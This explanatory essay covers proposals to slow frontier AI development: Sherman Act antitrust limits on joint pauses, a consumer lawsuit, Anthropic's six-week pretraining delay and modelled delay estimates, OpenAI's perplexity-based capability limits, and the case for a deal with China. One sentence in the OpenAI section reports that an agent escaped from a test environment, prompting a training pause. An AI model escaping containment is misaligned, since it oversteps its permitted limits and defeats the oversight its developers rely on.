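The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, limits how the labs can coordinate because it bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification. The standard examples include agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has exactly this form.

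The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. A lab that pauses by itself runs little risk because it has made no agreement. Labs could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. That would be easier to defend than a direct pact, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties needed to make it work also prove that an agreement exists.

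Courts might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs facing a catastrophic risk. But the labs' lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials approve.

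Four consumers filed the first lawsuit within about a week of Amodei's essay. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their case rests on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, highlights Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI would slow down by itself, which is legal. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have also needed more than similar behaviour to suggest that competitors made a deal.

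The companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, and the response was hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

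An article in Lawfare that March suggested a narrower solution, copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Congress could remove most of the problem by ordering every lab to stop at a given threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The labs may also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to government, even by competitors who would profit from the result.

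### The six-week delay

Amodei asked for a law of this kind on 30 November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. States could still pass stricter rules, and complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm.

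Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

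The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
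| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay does much less, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods. A waiting period achieves more because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland notes that the estimates are very uncertain and that the figure for the pretraining delay is probably a little low.

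Preventing catastrophe was only part of Anthropic's purpose, and six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if AI's overall progress hardly slows. But a delay of two or three days is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could make a real difference.

### OpenAI's capability limits

In a proposal published the same day, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and now it wanted every lab to accept limits. It said there should be changing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

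To measure progress it suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that labs agree not to go below until they can monitor their models well enough.

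Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores in reply and offered to work on shared measures. He called the score an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached the limit could keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning without changing the model's score, so the limit would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

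The proposal also left out the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In OpenAI's defence, it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

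### Who gains from a slowdown

Several critics think the labs are asking for what suits them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but calls his plan a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, and notes that he was not worried enough to postpone the company's listing. Amodei announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Thompson also accepts that the concern is genuine, but argues that slower progress would solve several business problems that rapid model improvement creates for the leading labs.

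Self-interest is a good reason to look closely at a proposal, but it doesn't settle whether the proposal would work. A private agreement would let the leading companies decide how fast everyone moves, and they could use it to protect their position. A law that required outside testing, imposed liability for harm and let a regulator block their models would be harder to turn to their advantage. The critics' case is much stronger against the antitrust exemption than against the legislation Amodei asked for in November.

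A different objection is that Anthropic is still racing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead a race to the top, and so encourages other labs to join both races. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, and because Amodei admits that a lab in second place can also influence the others.

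### The case for an international deal

Lifland supports most of the proposed law but thinks it would provide far too little time. He believes people need many years, not one or two, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot get those years by slowing down unilaterally.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. This plan still keeps a form of the counterweight argument for the worst case, but only after testing whether China will stop.

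Amodei rejects a pause and wants to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. The two policies can support each other if Washington will trade access to chips for limits it can verify. Otherwise, Beijing may see talk of safety as another way to keep China behind. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it would not limit what either country's labs may build.
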